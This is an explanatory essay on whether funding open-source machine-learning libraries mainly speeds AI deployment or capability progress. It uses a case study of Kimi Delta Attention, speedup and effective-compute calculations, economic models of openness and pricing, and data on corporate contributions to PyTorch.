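# Does funding open-source machine-learning libraries speed up AI deployment, AI capabilities, or both?

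## What machine-learning libraries do, and the claim about funding them

A library is reusable software that programmers call from their own programs. People use machine-learning libraries to build, train and run models, and most of the important ones are free to download, use and change. A framework is a large library in which developers write and train whole models. The best known are PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. Technology companies pay for much of this software, but foundations and governments also fund some of it. People who think stronger AI may arrive too soon worry that a grant for a free library could speed up the next generation of AI, not just help people use the AI that already exists.

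Diffusion is the spread of existing models and methods into products and everyday use, as when a hospital starts sorting its scans with an image classifier that is several years old. Capability progress is an improvement in what the best models can do, as when a new model solves problems that no earlier model could.

### From a paper to a product

A method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) shows where libraries come in. On 30 October 2025 Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, described it as part of their work on the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or a piece of one) draw on the tokens before it. The usual form stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token, so its memory grows with the text. KDA keeps a single matrix of fixed size and rewrites it at each token:

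$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $S$ is the memory, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the current token's key and value, $\alpha_t$ sets how fast each row of the memory fades, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token changes the memory. At each step, the model fades the old memory a little, removes some of what was stored under $k_t$, and adds the new value. In the paper's own tests, a model that mixes KDA with ordinary attention needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens.

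Someone then has to turn that line into code. A naive version works through the text one token at a time and leaves most of a graphics chip idle. Zhang and colleagues devised a version that handles tokens in chunks, and they released their kernel, the small program that runs on the chip itself. *Flash Linear Attention*, a free library of such kernels, added KDA in the same month. For the rest of the model's code a team can turn to Transformers, the library of the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) puts its stock at more than 400 model designs and its installs at over 3 million a day, a figure that includes automated rebuilds and so is no count of users. Without these libraries a team would rebuild the model from the paper's equations and then hunt for the places where its version differed from the original. Many data scientists lack the mathematical training for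 that, as Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* pointed out when TensorFlow and PyTorch still shared the field. (Transformers has since dropped TensorFlow.)

Training lowers a model's error by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to every parameter, which PyTorch computes by automatic differentiation. It records each operation as the model computes its output, then works backward through the record, applying the chain rule with a stored derivative for each kind of operation. One backward pass yields all the derivatives, whereas changing the parameters one at a time to estimate them would take billions of passes. Without a framework, a team would have to derive the formulas by hand and redo the work whenever it changed the model. PyTorch can't differentiate custom kernels automatically,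 so someone still has to write the backward step for them, but *Flash Linear Attention* provides kernels with that step already written.

Large models also need many chips at once. TorchTitan and Nvidia's Megatron Core divide the parameters and the data among the chips, pass intermediate results between them and combine the derivatives. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a large model from Motif Technologies, cites both. In March 2026 *Flash Linear Attention* added a way to split one long text across several chips when training with KDA. Without such libraries, developers would have to write this communication code themselves, and a mistake in it can waste weeks of expensive computing.

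Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run the weights, whether or not the training code and data are public. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses KDA in most of its layers. Most such files are on the Hugging Face Hub, a download site, and Hugging Face counts more than a million there that work with Transformers. Without a shared format, developers would each invent their own, and users would have to write converters.

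The weights need serving software, such as vLLM, to run them for users. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced working support on the day the weights came out. The software has to batch requests from many users, spread the model over at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips (or sixteen of the older B200), and separate the model's answer from its reasoning and its calls to outside tools. It uses XGrammar, another free library, to restrict the tool calls to a valid format.

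KDA made one part of this much harder. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and a server saves work by reusing what it has already computed for that text. Ordinary attention keeps a separate entry for each token, so the server can cut the stored record wherever two requests diverge. KDA overwrites its matrix at every token, so the server can reuse earlier work only if it saved a copy of the matrix at the right point, and these copies are large. vLLM's solution, described in a preview (vLLM, 2026), was a redesigned cache that can register copies at finer intervals. The team expects it to serve other models of the same mixed type. A company hosting Kimi K3 on its own software would have had to solve this problem itself. vLLM later had support ready on release day for Kimi K3.1 Pro too.

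The remaining step is to build the application. vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so developers can often switch an existing program to it with little rewriting. The llama.cpp library runs models on personal computers, as do finished apps such as LM Studio and Jan. Developers still have to write the product around the model, including checks for model errors. For example, the vLLM team found that Kimi K3 sometimes produced tool calls in a format the parser did not expect, so the calls came back empty. The team advised developers to test for this on their own traffic.

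Nine months passed between the KDA paper and the release of Kimi K3's weights. It is hard to credit the libraries with that speed, since Moonshot invented the method and wrote the first kernels itself. Yandex, the Russian search company, is a better test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) reports that Yandex trained a model with KDA from scratch as part of its work on its Alice AI assistant, and that the whole development took about six months. But code for the attention layer removes only one of many obstacles, and most of the work the paper describes was on other things. The team rebuilt the training data, and it credits better collection and rewriting of documents with the largest gains in factual knowledge.

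### The claim

The claim about funding comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where the risks of AI are a major topic. The question was *Would (myopic) general public good producers significantly accelerate the development of AGI?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The person asking was helping to build a market in impact certificates, through which funders pay for public goods after these have proved useful. Such a market might direct a lot of money to free software without regard to long-term harm, which is why the question says "myopic". If that would bring AGI much closer, the builders might abandon the project or, more likely, try to make the market account for such harm.

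The asker had two conflicting intuitions. Economics suggested that free software must be undersupplied, because a producer cannot charge everyone who benefits. Yet private companies appeared to be producing and releasing all the code AI needed, in which case more funding would change little. That appearance may have been misleading, because outsiders cannot see the code that companies keep private.

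One reply quoted a chat message from a friend called Rai, who expected funding for free machine-learning libraries to mostly shorten the time between a researcher's paper and the model's use in a vast number of real projects. Rai did not expect it to bring stronger AI sooner directly, because the libraries would give people ready-made tools that are easy to use. For example, once convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images, had become popular, training a classifier for almost any set of pictures was trivial. But the funding could have an indirect effect, because if weaker AI reached the market faster, investors would see the gains from research more easily and might put more money into stronger systems.

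Rai thought that how much this would matter depended on whether there was a deployment overhang, a gap between what existing models could do in practice and what people used them for. Rai cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence for an overhang, and asked why not everybody had a competent virtual assistant yet. The counterexamples were self-driving cars and AI in medicine, where progress had been slow because capability research skips over much of what blocks practical use. Both examples are dated (assistants built on language models are now ordinary products), but people still disagree about whether there is an overhang.

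The message leaves out that an overhang alone is not enough for funding to have the effect Rai describes. The cause of the overhang matters more than its size. Better libraries will close the gap if awkward software is keeping a capable model out of use, but they won't if the cause is legal liability or slow approval of medical devices.

Rai also thought that much depended on what the money paid for, and contrasted giving everyone advanced pre-trained reinforcement-learning models with giving everyone interpretable and robust models. The person who quoted the message had been thinking of something more basic, such as cchardet, a small library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Many websites declare the wrong encoding, so better detection would make some garbled pages usable as training data, or save a developer a day of fixing encodings by hand. There are thousands of such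 libraries. Rai answered that for libraries this basic, the question becomes one about speeding up industry and innovation in general. That seems right, although extra training data also contributes directly, if only slightly, to stronger models.

### Where the claim could fail

Rai assumes that money makes libraries better. That depends on additionality, the part of a funded result that would not have existed without the funding. For Kimi K3 support in vLLM, additionality would probably have been close to zero. According to vLLM, Moonshot shared the design before the release and contributed code, while Nvidia and AMD worked on kernels for their own chips. These companies all had their own reasons to want the model running on the first day, so a donor who paid for the same work would mostly have replaced their money. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, also contributed. He rewrote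 one of Moonshot's KDA kernels to run better on an older Nvidia chip, and the vLLM team validated his improvements within a day and built them in. Donations may achieve more when they support people like him, or neglected software like cchardet, than when they support projects that large companies already need.

Better libraries could speed up diffusion by saving developers work. According to Hugging Face, a model added to Transformers becomes available at once in vLLM and similar programs, so nobody has to rewrite it for each one. Hugging Face is describing its own product here. Its account establishes that the libraries save work, but not how much sooner a hospital or bank uses the model, which also depends on data, staff and trust.

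The most doubtful part of the claim is that libraries do not directly bring stronger AI sooner. Researchers also want easy-to-use tools. *ParaTTT* (2026) introduced a layer that keeps learning while the model reads, built mostly from kernels in *Flash Linear Attention*. It computed one of the derivatives it needed by transposing the last step of an existing kernel, and the rest required only two new kernels. Its models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so this is evidence that libraries make new research easier, not that the best models improved as a result.

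Serving software is also used in training, which makes it a more striking case because its purpose seems to be purely deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating the attempts efficiently requires the same software that answers users. By the time Kimi K3 was released, the vLLM team had added support for using it in this step, and Moonshot's engineers had earlier described at a vLLM meeting how they ran reinforcement-learning workloads for a previous Kimi model. A grant that made vLLM faster might therefore help a hospital run a model and a developer train the next one. The size of the second effect depends on whether frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best current performance, use the free version or have something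 better of their own.

The indirect effect through investors could exist even if libraries contributed nothing to research. In that case, the evidence for it would be in the financing of AI companies rather than in the speed of experiments.

### Why releasing a model is different

Much of the evidence on openness in AI concerns open-weight models, and it doesn't automatically apply to libraries, which provide developers with something different. Yandex has used both. Its October 2025 model started from the weights of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the company continued the training on several trillion tokens of its own choosing. For the 2026 model, the Alice AI Team started from random weights and trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in the main phase alone. The team got a method from KDA but still had to do the training itself, whereas Qwen's weights were the result of a training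 run whose computing had already been paid for.

Libraries and open weights also differ in running costs. Many libraries work on an ordinary computer. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls open weights on their own "inert", because most people cannot use a large model unless somebody supplies the chips and the engineering, and because the later training and tools that make a model useful often stay private. Open weights can also come with weaker licences. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models contains restrictions and allows the company to revoke it. Few donors could pay for a leading model in the way they might sustain a library. Tan and colleagues observe that well-funded companies trained all the strongest open models, and that in May 2025 a small Llama model drew about 6 million downloads a month, compared with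 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI.

Released weights also compete directly with the companies that sell access to the best models, which pushes those companies to improve and cut prices. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, use it to teach a smaller one, or let it answer requests that Anthropic's model refuses. A better version of PyTorch doesn't compete with these companies' models, and it lowers their costs along with everyone else's. Findings about released models are therefore some evidence of how free access spreads AI, but the findings about prices and investors may not apply to libraries.

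## What economic reasoning predicts

A grant for an open-source library can affect AI by four routes. It can make existing models cheaper to deploy, let researchers run experiments faster, get more work out of each chip, or change how much people invest in stronger models. Rai expected most of the effect to be on deployment, and thought any effect on capabilities would come through investors. Economic reasoning shows what would have to be true for each route to matter and roughly how large the effects could be, but it can't settle whether Rai was right.

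### Four routes from a grant to an outcome

Deployment gets cheaper when a library does work that every hospital or bank would otherwise pay its own programmers to do. As with Rai's overhang, this speeds up diffusion only if programming is holding projects back. Saving money can matter as well as saving time, because some firms drop projects that would cost slightly more than they earned, and a free library may make those projects profitable.

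In research, a better library saves time between having an idea and testing it. How much that helps depends on whether researchers' time can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In the baseline version, labour and computing were strong substitutes, so saving researchers' time would speed up progress even with the same chips. In an alternative version, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more and more computing, they were strong complements, so more of one would achieve very little without more of the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is closer to the second answer. Its main model leaves out researchers, and adding them made little difference. Halving the growth of computing slowed the growth in the length of tasks AI can do by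 50% in the main model and by about 45% with researchers included.

A kernel that gets 20% more work out of a chip is as good as having 20% more chips for the same job. This would bring stronger AI sooner only if frontier developers run the free code or copy ideas from it, and only if their own code isn't already as efficient. Any gain would apply to experiments as well as large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Efficient kernels would therefore let a company run more experiments even if its researchers worked no faster.

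Better open-source libraries could increase or reduce investment in AI capabilities. If they bring in more paying customers, the income can pay for more chips, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. But they also note that AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment, so the effect depends heavily on whether wider use changes what investors expect. *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends writing free libraries to make AI companies less attractive to investors. If a library made it very easy to replace OpenAI's model with one from Anthropic or Meta, the companies would have to compete on price and their profits would fall. The plan could backfire, according to the post, by speeding up adoption a little. More use of AI leads to more money for stronger AI only if the companies that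 train the models keep enough of what users pay.

### How much a better tool speeds up a project

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and the team spends a share $s$ of it on tooling, the work that a library can help with. A tool that makes this part $k$ times faster shortens it from $s$ to $s/k$. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

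If a tool doubles the speed of tooling work ($k=2$), a twelve-month deployment project that spends half its time on tooling finishes in nine months, or 1.33 times as fast. A twelve-month research project limited by chips and ideas might spend only a fifth of its time on tooling, in which case it still takes almost eleven months, or 1.11 times as fast. These shares are illustrative and have not been measured. Even if the tool made tooling work instant, the deployment project would go only twice as fast and the research project 1.25 times as fast.

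Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has encountered it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint.

The formula is strict in one respect. The team needs the same amount of tooling work as before and just finishes it sooner, whereas real researchers might use a faster tool to do more, such as testing five variants of an idea instead of two. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a more flexible formula in a note on how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic:

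$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spend coding. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics. Its inputs multiply, and more of one can partly replace another. If the amount of code rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor $M^\beta$. If researchers spend half their time coding and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 2.83, while the strict formula gives only 1.78 for a tool that is eight times as fast. The results are much closer for a tool that is twice as fast: 1.41 instead of 1.33 for deployment, and 1.15 instead of 1.11 for research. A grant is more likely to produce an improvement of that size, so the choice of formula matters less than the shares.

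Faster coding doesn't shorten the weeks in a research project when researchers wait for chips or results. This supports Rai's claim as long as chips are scarce, even though researchers in METR's example spend about half their time on code, which seems to put research on a par with deployment. If researchers had plenty of chips, tooling would take up a larger share of their projects, and a better library might help them as much as it helps a hospital.

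### What an efficiency gain is worth in time

The gain from more efficient chips is easiest to express in days. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by how efficiently the software and methods turn it into performance. Suppose it grows $G$-fold a year. A one-time gain of factor $e$ then takes developers to a level that they would otherwise have reached $\Delta$ years later:

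$$e\,G^{t} = G^{t+\Delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{\ln e}{\ln G}$$

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. A well-known estimate is that efficiency grows threefold a year, so $G = 5 \times 3 = 15$. A 20% gain ($e=1.2$) then equals 0.067 years of growth at this combined rate, or about 25 days. That is about one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, where the best score rises by 14 points a year.

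The threefold figure comes from the main phase of training and leaves out later refinements, and newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including central estimates of 6 and 16 times a year. The author's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60, but measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing capability falls, which need not be the rate at the frontier. With computing growing fivefold in every case, these rates give:

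| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year ($G$) | Value of a one-time 20% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 29 days |
| 3× | 15× | 25 days |
| 6× | 30× | 20 days |
| 10× | 50× | 17 days |
| 60× | 300× | 12 days |

The same gain saves less time when the field is moving faster, because developers would have reached that level sooner anyway. Estimates of efficiency growth are very uncertain, but the time saved stays between about two and four weeks.

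A 20% gain in this calculation applies to the whole of training, which is a lot to expect from one library. If a new kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes up a fifth of training time, the formula for projects gives an overall speedup of 1.11 times, which is worth about 14 days in this calculation.

The calculation also assumes that $e$ is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is wrong for some of the most important advances. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The key innovations they tested from that period explained less than a factor of ten at small scales, and much of the rest depended on scale. Epoch AI describes one of their experiments, in which the advantage of a modern transformer (the design behind today's language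 models) over an older type of network grew from 6.3 to 26 times as computing increased thirtyfold. The gain from a faster kernel for an existing design probably varies less with scale. But if a library helps somebody find a design that scales better, the gain could be worth far more than 25 days, and no formula can give the probability of that in advance.

### When repeated gains change the rate

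A one-time gain of 25 days is a level effect. Every later model arrives 25 days earlier, but the rate of progress doesn't change. A growth effect is a lasting increase in that rate, and it matters much more over time.

Repeated gains can make effective compute grow faster. If funding added a 20% gain every year beyond what developers would have achieved anyway, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Developers would gain another 25 days each year, or about eight months over a decade. But this requires new gains every year, and some kinds run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already get 50% of the possible work out of a chip, they can improve by a factor of two at most. At $G=15$, that would put developers about three months ahead in total, and four gains of 20% would use it up.

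Progress could also speed up if each gain made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues write this in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the speed at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. In their basic model, with the number of researchers and the computing for training held fixed, the total feedback is

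$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The first term is the effect of past improvements on new ones, which is negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. The second is the feedback through AI itself, because better efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. If $\mathcal{E}$ is exactly 1, the 25-day head start from a one-time gain stays constant. Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, so the head start slowly shrinks. Above 1, the head start from even a single donation would grow.

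Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration. That would require one more point on Epoch AI's index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate the gain at about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it is rising. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that AI companies have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, and any value above 1 would mean acceleration once AI did all the research. Epoch AI's author is more doubtful, because if many efficiency gains only appear in larger training runs, software can't improve very quickly unless computing grows too.

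Fast progress is poor evidence that AI is amplifying its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. It shows that AI can improve quickly without this amplification, and that the amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. A funder therefore couldn't rely on the trend in benchmark scores to tell whether the effect of a 20% gain would remain limited to weeks.

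### Work that would have happened anyway

These estimates all assume that none of the gains would have happened without the grant, so each must be multiplied by the share the grant actually caused. If companies would have produced 90% of a gain themselves, the 25 days become 2.5, and the deployment savings also shrink by 90%. If a company would have written the same kernel six months later, the grant gives everyone the kernel six months early and makes little difference after that.

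Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who studied open-source machine-learning software at MIT, explain that large firms pay for much of it to recruit developers, influence the direction of the field, and make their existing products more valuable. For example, software and chips are complements, so a cloud company earns more when free software leads people to rent more chips. Extra funding therefore probably makes the least difference to the libraries most likely to affect frontier training.

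Automation could further reduce the effect of funding. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently. If AI systems can write and test fast kernels, a donor who pays people to do the same may bring the work forward only slightly.

Displaced money is still available to spend, however. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, mention a study of Malawi in which subsidised fertiliser partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought. Those farmers would have had money left for other things, as would a company if a donor paid for software it would otherwise have funded itself. The company might spend the savings on chips, so a grant with no effect on the library could still have a small effect on AI capabilities.

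### Libraries beneath several inputs

One library can affect several of these routes at once, and economists and engineers represent this differently. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell begin with the "AI production function" of AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, in which progress depends on inputs such as computing power, talent and data. Economists often write such a function in Cobb-Douglas form, like METR's formula above, where each input has an exponent. If an input's exponent were 0.3, a 1% increase in that input would raise output by about 0.3%.

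It isn't obvious how to account for a free library here. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result: if a company spends its budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the costs. That works for chips and salaries. But PyTorch costs nothing to download, so its exponent would be zero, as if a developer could do without it. Its value is instead counted as part of the productivity of the researchers and chips that depend on it.

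Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell prefer a Wardley map, a diagram that starts from what somebody wants to build and shows what each part depends on. Building a deep-learning model requires a framework such as PyTorch. The framework depends on a compiler, which turns the model into efficient instructions. The compiler depends on a common format for describing models, and that format depends on the chip. The map shows that a fault in the compiler would affect everybody who relies on the layers above it. It also suggests where money would help. The two researchers argued that frameworks had matured and were no longer the bottleneck, so attention would move to less developed parts such as compilers. On that view, another grant for a framework achieves less than the same grant for a compiler.

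But the map has no numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how much a better compiler would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two approaches in their model. They draw a graph of what depends on what, give each arrow an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the paths. As an invented example, suppose a better library gets 2% more work out of the chips, 3% more out of the researchers and 1% more out of the data, and the exponents of these inputs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Progress then rises by 1% through the chips, 0.9% through the researchers and 0.2% through the data, or 2.1% in total. Counting only the researchers' time would miss more than half of this. That is a problem for the claim that libraries mostly help deployment, because several effects on research can add up even if each is small.

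### A model of openness and pricing

The companies that sell AI models can also respond to a subsidy, by changing their prices or by making their models harder to adapt. Xu and colleagues analyse this in a formal model with two periods. A developer sells access to its model at a fee $w$ per unit of use and chooses its openness $\eta$, which covers everything it publishes that makes the model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation and tools. A second company, the deployer, builds an application. It chooses an effort $Q$, which also determines how much people use the product, and earns $\theta$ per unit of use. Its profit in the first period is

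$$(\theta - w)\,Q - \frac{c\,Q^2}{1+\eta}$$

where $c$ is the basic cost of adapting a model. The deployer does best with $Q = (1+\eta)(\theta-w)/2c$, so it invests more when the fee is low and the model is open.

In the second period, a rival offers another model at a low fee. The deployer can reuse some of what the first developer published, so openness makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. But the deployer has also learned to work with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay. The deployer stays when $\ell Q \ge \eta$, where $\ell$ is the strength of this learning.

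The developer's best strategy depends on the strength of learning, $\ell$. When learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that it will lose the deployer. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching less attractive. When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee to encourage use, because the deployer will gain experience that keeps it from leaving.

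Forcing such a developer to be fully open can reduce investment in applications. Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with $\theta=5$, $c=1$, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness of at most 1.5. With these values and $\ell=0.26$, their equations give an effort of 5.4 in the first period and 13.6 in the second. If a regulator requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer and has no reason to charge the low fee. At the high fee, first-period effort falls to 3.1, while second-period effort rises to 14.1. Total welfare drops by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The result is fragile, since at $\ell=0.25$ the same rule raises welfare by about 6%.

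A subsidy for using the model can fail in a similar way. It makes each unit of use more profitable, so the developer may abandon the low fee and restrict openness. In another of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the fees are 2.5 and 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the developer switches to the high fee, the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8 without it. The deployer then invests less in both periods, and welfare falls even without counting the cost of the subsidy.

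Xu and colleagues don't study a free library that works with every model, but a lower $c$ can represent one. Lowering $c$ usually raises the deployer's effort. If the developer doesn't change its strategy, cutting $c$ by a tenth raises that effort by at least a ninth. But easier adaptation also leads to more use and so to more learning, which can lead the developer to restrict openness. In the first illustration with $\ell=0.18$, the same cut in $c$ has this result, and the first effort falls from 3.1 to 1.9. This possibility is a reason to check how model sellers respond to a subsidy, but it arises only in a narrow range of $\ell$, so it gives little reason to expect that libraries will slow down deployment.

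These results depend on several assumptions. The developer can choose between only two fees, which makes its responses abrupt. The deployer considers only the current period when deciding how much to invest, so it ignores the future value of what it learns. In the basic version, none of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. When some does, the openness trap can disappear, and the common request format of software such as vLLM makes this carryover more likely. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and leave out research spending, so their results apply to diffusion, not capability progress.

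## Evidence on whether funding produces better libraries

Whether a grant improves a library depends on who already pays for the software and how they respond when someone else starts paying or takes control.

### Who pays now

Companies support most of the important libraries, mainly by having their employees write the code. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) counted the commits (submitted sets of code changes) to PyTorch from its beginnings until 2024. Meta employees made 71% of them, employees of other companies made 18%, and everyone else made 11%, although this last group included more than half of the contributors. Meta's true share may be higher, because some of its employees may have used private email addresses.

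The picture is similar for the three and a half years that Yue and Nagle studied most closely, April 2020 to September 2023:

| Company | Business | People contributing to PyTorch | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Social media, PyTorch's founder | 1,402 | 52,851 |
| Nvidia | Chips | 65 | 4,028 |
| Quansight | Data science and engineering | 22 | 3,703 |
| Google | Search, cloud and its own AI chips | 44 | 1,614 |
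| Microsoft | Software and cloud | 80 | 1,473 |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | 47 | 1,081 |
| Intel | Chips | 83 | 1,058 |
| OpenAI | AI models | 5 | 41 |
| Hugging Face | AI models and tools | 9 | 12 |

These are rough measures of work, since one commit may correct a spelling mistake and another may add a major feature. Even so, 22 people at Quansight made almost as many commits as 65 at Nvidia, which suggests that a small paid team can do a lot. OpenAI uses PyTorch but contributed little by these measures, so a company can depend on a library while leaving nearly all the work to others.

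Since September 2022, PyTorch has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft held the first board seats, and IBM, Intel, Hugging Face and others joined later. The Linux Foundation mainly contributes marketing, conferences and administration, while PyTorch's original maintainers still lead the technical work. Money given to such a foundation may therefore help a library without paying anyone to write code.

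Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, the US National Science Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, also fund open-source software, and some investors give grants to developers. These funders can pay for useful work even if it won't sell chips or cloud services, so they are a better model for the donor in Rai's claim than Meta or Nvidia.

### Why companies give libraries away

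Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, meaning that they handed over control of a project, not money. The study drew on the companies' pitches and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies saw giving up control as a way to attract outside developers, cut their own costs and influence industry standards. The companies' own developers often pushed for the donation, so we can't explain every case as corporate strategy.

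A company benefits when its tools become the standard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had been very valuable because it helped Meta use outside research. If a university lab writes its method in PyTorch, Meta's engineers can try it without translating the code. PyTorch's popularity also helps Meta recruit, since developers who learned it as students need less training when they join.

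Other companies contribute because they sell products used with the libraries, such as chips. Google has its own frameworks but also contributes to PyTorch. According to Yue and Nagle, almost all its commits went to the part that makes PyTorch run on Google's own chips, which it rents to customers. Nvidia has a similar interest. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company's lasting advantage comes from the software, systems and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves.

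A company may also release a library to hurt a rival. In the forum discussion where the claim about funding arose, one person argued that Facebook gave away its AI frameworks to undermine Google, whose strategy depended on being better at AI than anyone else. Good tools are not much of an advantage if every company can download similar ones for free. The person gave no evidence that Facebook intended this, but Osborne reviews research that lists undercutting a competitor's product among companies' motives for supporting open-source software.

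### Would the work have happened anyway?

The strongest objection to funding libraries is based on these motives. In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter argued that companies have enough reason to produce machine-learning tools and that volunteers can't keep up with those companies. The commenter's example was mygrad, a small volunteer library that does automatic differentiation but can't compete with PyTorch.

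PyTorch's commit numbers support much of this argument. Meta's employees made more than 50,000 commits in three and a half years, so a grant for one or two programmers would have added little by comparison. But the objection is weaker for some of the work a library needs. Meta wants PyTorch to work for its own purposes and Google wants it to work on Google's chips, so neither has much reason to fix a problem that affects only small organisations with old hardware.

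The same respondent recognised this and expected charitable funders to concentrate on neglected areas such as testing and verification. These are plausible candidates, because a good test suite benefits all users a little and gives no company much of an advantage over its competitors. Maintenance has the same problem, and Osborne notes that most companies don't give back enough to sustain the open-source projects they rely on. None of this establishes that testing is the most neglected part of any particular library, and the respondent gave no figures.

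Companies reportedly keep a lot of AI code private, especially for self-driving cars. This gives donors some reason to fund open-source libraries, but a modest grant is unlikely to persuade a company to release code that it keeps secret for its commercial value. A donor would have to pay other people to write a free version.

### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

PyTorch's move to the Linux Foundation in September 2022 lets researchers study how companies respond when a library's governance changes. Meta could decide the project's direction alone before the move, but afterwards it had to share strategic decisions with the other companies on the board. PyTorch was free both before and after, so new access to the code couldn't explain a change in outside contributions.

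Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors for 42 months. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles, and recorded whether each person made any commits in a given month. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because a few companies knew about the plan before Meta announced it.

A simple comparison of activity before and after the move would be misleading, since anything else that happened at the time could have affected it. Yue and Nagle therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. They compared employees of outside companies with people who had no known company affiliation. Before the transition, an average contributor from an outside company had an 11.16% chance of making a commit in a given month. After the move, this was 15.03%. For unaffiliated people it rose from 3.59%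 to 4.39%. The estimated effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two increases:

$$(15.03 - 11.16) - (4.39 - 3.59) = 3.07$$

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally. It gives the effect of the move only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the move didn't affect the comparison group. The second condition probably fails, because unaffiliated people may also prefer to contribute to a project that Meta doesn't control, which would make the estimate too low.

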